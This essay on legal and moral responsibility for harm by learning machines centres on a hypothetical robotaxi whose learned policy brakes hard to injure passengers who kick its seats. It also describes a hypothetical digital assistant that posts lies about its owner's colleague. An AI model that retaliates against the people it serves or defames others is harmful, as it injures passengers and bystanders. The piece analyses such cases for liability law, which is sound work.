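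### Releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice

Even if the company couldn't predict the braking, it knew it was releasing a machine whose behaviour it couldn't fully predict. Someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day doesn't know where the sparks will land, but is still responsible if they set fire to a neighbour's shed.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to advertise the dangers. He adds that there may have been no safe alternative, and he argues more generally that society can't do without learning machines. This might be true of a Mars rover, another of his examples, but it is hard to believe of a taxi, because the company could freeze the policy, limit what the policy controls, or employ drivers.

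This reply seems to answer Matthias's argument in most cases that matter for the taxi, although it doesn't make every injury equally blameworthy. A company that staged thousands of abusive rides and installed a shield took a much smaller risk than one that did neither. Both might owe the passenger the same compensation, but only the second would deserve serious blame.

### Is the gap something people create?

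Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, objects that Matthias confuses the decision to use a machine that nobody can fully understand or control with the separate decision to let nobody answer for what it does. Johnson treats responsibility as accountability, a relationship in which someone owes others an explanation and may face consequences. People create such relationships through laws, contracts and professional codes, so a machine's complexity can't abolish them.

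Johnson also rejects the assumption that technology develops along a fixed path towards machines beyond human control. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. She thinks there are good reasons to keep holding people responsible, chiefly that doing so pressures developers to make their machines safe.

This is a persuasive answer to the claim that a gap is inevitable. It doesn't show that any particular country has closed the gap, and Johnson accepts that people could still negotiate an arrangement where nobody answers for the harm. Matthias seems to have moved towards a political view of the problem. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that to close the gap, society has to confront the big technology companies and wealthy people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

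Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are several gaps, and that Matthias described only one of them. In the taxi company they might look like this:

- **Culpability:** everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody is open to fair blame for the injury.
- **Moral accountability:** the engineers can't explain to the passenger, or to one another, why the taxi braked.
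- **Public accountability:** the licensing authority can't explain why it approved the policy, because the people who understood it work for a private company.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who write the reward don't see preventing passengers' injuries as part of their job.

An insurance payout would help the passenger but leave most of these problems unsolved. The gap in active responsibility probably matters most for prevention, since someone who felt responsible for passengers might have asked what sharp braking would do to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that such gaps can arise without a system that learns. Large organisations have long caused harm to which many people contributed a little and for which no one person was clearly to blame.

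"Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence" criticises people who treat the responsibility gap as hopeless, those who dismiss it, and those who expect a single technical or legal fix to close it. It proposes designing the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. That aim is sensible, but the paper only outlines it, and an official would still have to turn it into requirements, such as having a named person approve the reward the system learns from.

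Some philosophers now argue that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible instead of too few. This describes the taxi case quite well, since half a dozen teams could have prevented the braking, but it also lets each team point to the others. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap in responsibility, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. If a careful company compensates a passenger for an unforeseeable injury, it seems acceptable that nobody is to blame.

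### Could the taxi answer for itself?

Etzioni and Etzioni think the question rests on a mistake about what machines are. If a car starts speeding or tailgating, they say, people should ask how to reprogram it, and there is no point in helping it acquire better values as one might with a person. This is the right attitude to the taxi, but reprogramming it only helps future passengers and doesn't pay for the treatment of the one who is already hurt.

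Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) is more open to holding machines responsible. It describes a hypothetical digital assistant that adapts to its owner for years and then posts lies about the owner's colleague. It predicts that the assistant's design and experience would both have caused this, in proportions that nobody can work out. Society might then find it useful to treat the assistant like a corporation or a dangerous animal, perhaps with compulsory insurance.

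The insurance is a good idea, but it doesn't require anyone to treat the machine as responsible. A corporation can pay damages because it owns things, but a taxi owns nothing, so its owner would pay any fine. It is also easier to work out whether design or experience caused the harm when the taxi's company has kept every version and can retrain them.

The public may still want to punish the machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews evidence that people blame AI systems for harm. In studies by Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish an AI but mostly wouldn't grant it assets or independence, and doubted that punishment would deter it. In another experiment, people gave up some of their own reward to reduce the reward of a computer that had cheated them. Ungless and colleagues warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which victims still feel wronged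 after a court has punished a developer.

There is very little research on this, but the passenger would probably benefit more from a clear explanation of why the taxi braked, and proof that the company has corrected the problem, than from seeing the taxi crushed in front of cameras. A company might be tempted to crush it, but that would destroy evidence and leave the same policy running in 1,999 other taxis.

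### European law on products that keep learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products whether or not anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to make their national laws comply, and the old directive of 1985 still covers earlier products. Software counts as a product, and a company that builds taxis for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

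The passenger has to prove that the taxi was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider whether the product can keep learning after release and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The taxi company would struggle to argue that nobody expected passengers to kick the seats, because its own reward function deducts points for damage to the cabin.

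A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, including an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control. So the defence that the taxi learned its harmful behaviour after release should fail if the taxi learned through batch updates, and very probably also if it learned in service.

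The company has another defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so the company can't rely on its own failure to look. It is weak here because paired rides would have exposed the braking. It would be stronger if training on tailgaters had unexpectedly changed how the taxi treats passengers, because researchers have shown the effects of training spreading to other behaviour in language models but not in driving policies.

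A passenger could rarely prove any of this without the company's records. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the taxi was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the passenger shows that her allegation is likely to be true. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

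The duty to disclose covers evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that had already erased the cabin video might say it has nothing to hand over. The passenger should ask it to preserve the records as soon as possible. She generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable, but most companies would erase cabin video long before that period ended.

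It is less clear which rules apply when a taxi that entered service in 2025 injures someone after a software update in 2027. The old directive covers the car, but a lawyer could argue that the update is software and therefore a new product under the new rules. The courts may have to settle the point.

Suppliers can be liable as well. If another company made the defective driving software and the carmaker built it into the taxi, the passenger can claim the full amount from either. A taxi operator would also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the cars without the carmaker's consent before putting them into service. If the operator ran them as delivered, the passenger would have to rely on other national laws to claim against it.

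### California and the defence that the AI did it

California lawmakers have rejected one version of the responsibility gap. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, added by AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without this rule, according to a California Legislature analysis, they might argue that the system's independence absolves them. The law firm Baker Botts reports that the section took effect on 1 January 2026.

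The taxi company therefore can't escape liability by saying that the taxi taught itself to brake. But the company isn't automatically liable under the law. It can still present evidence about what caused the injury and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and PolicyRisk's *AB 316* notes that parties can also present evidence of other people's fault. The company could use Matthias's point about prediction to argue that the braking was unforeseeable. Its test records would be crucial, and the argument would be difficult to make if it had never tested its taxis with abusive passengers.

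### Can existing negligence law cope?

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can handle accidents involving autonomous systems under existing law. The old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer negligence from the circumstances when an accident doesn't normally happen without carelessness. The victim therefore doesn't have to find the fault among millions of lines of software, which many lawyers feared nobody could do. Modern vehicles also record their accidents in great detail, which makes such inferences easier.

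His main case began in San Francisco in December 2017. A Cruise car travelling at 12 miles per hour started to change lanes, then moved back and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors the next month, accusing the car itself of driving negligently. The parties settled, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent.

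Casey's argument is convincing for crashes like this, where the logs show what the car did and people can compare it with competent driving. It also works for a single hard stop on an empty road. It works less well for showing that the taxi retaliates, because one trip's log can't show that the taxi treats quiet passengers differently. The passenger needs the replays or the fleet's records to show that.

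The kicking creates another difficulty. Traditionally, *res ipsa loquitur* applies only if the injured person didn't help cause the accident, and the company would say that she did. A motorcyclist who ran into the back of the taxi wouldn't have this problem, though he might have to explain why he was following so closely.

### Who answers in Britain

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" by itself in the intended places and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers for how the vehicle drives and may face sanctions if it breaks the rules. The regulator therefore knows in advance which company to approach, whatever an investigation later finds about the reward or the data.

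The government must also publish safety principles. According to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024), these should aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver wouldn't throw a passenger against her seat belt for kicking a seat, so the taxi that did this would fall short, however few crashes its fleet had.

The official text marks Part 1 of the Act, which contains the authorisation scheme, as not yet in force. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for evidence on insurance, sanctions and incident investigation. *Beyond the green light* (Gardner, 2026) reported that this consultation was still open in January 2026. Compensation comes mainly under a 2018 act, which makes a self-driving car's insurer pay the injured person and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

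### When the passenger started it

Under the EU directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. California's general negligence law similarly makes an exception for injuries that people bring on themselves, deliberately or through carelessness (California Legislature, 2025). California courts usually reduce damages in proportion to each side's fault. If the passenger's injury cost $20,000 and a court found her 20% at fault, she would receive $16,000.

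The company would argue, with support from its own replays, that the taxi wouldn't have braked if she hadn't kicked the seat. But the kick can be a cause of her injury without being a fault that should count against her. She risked damaging a seat, which the company can charge her for, but she had no reason to expect the taxi to respond by injuring her. A large reduction in her compensation would also let the company pay less because its taxi had singled out the people it hurt. A court could reasonably make no reduction for the kicking, although the outcome would depend on national law and the details of the case.

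Other conduct should weigh more heavily. If she had taken off her seat belt, she would have ignored an obvious danger, which might have caused part of her injury. If she had grabbed the steering wheel, she might have caused the crash directly. But if she was kicking because of a seizure, she was not at fault.

Anyone else who is hurt has a stronger claim than the abusive passenger. Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the taxi's braking injured a motorcyclist or another passenger, the company would owe them no less because someone else was kicking the seat. An exception applies if the injured person is responsible for the person at fault. A court might reduce a father's compensation, for example, if his child did the kicking and he didn't try to stop it.

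The directive doesn't allow a manufacturer to limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so the company couldn't avoid liability under it by saying in its terms of service that abusive passengers ride at their own risk. A sign in the cabin warning that the taxi may brake sharply if passengers kick the seats might make the passenger seem more at fault, but it would also prove that the company knew about the braking and kept the taxi on the road.
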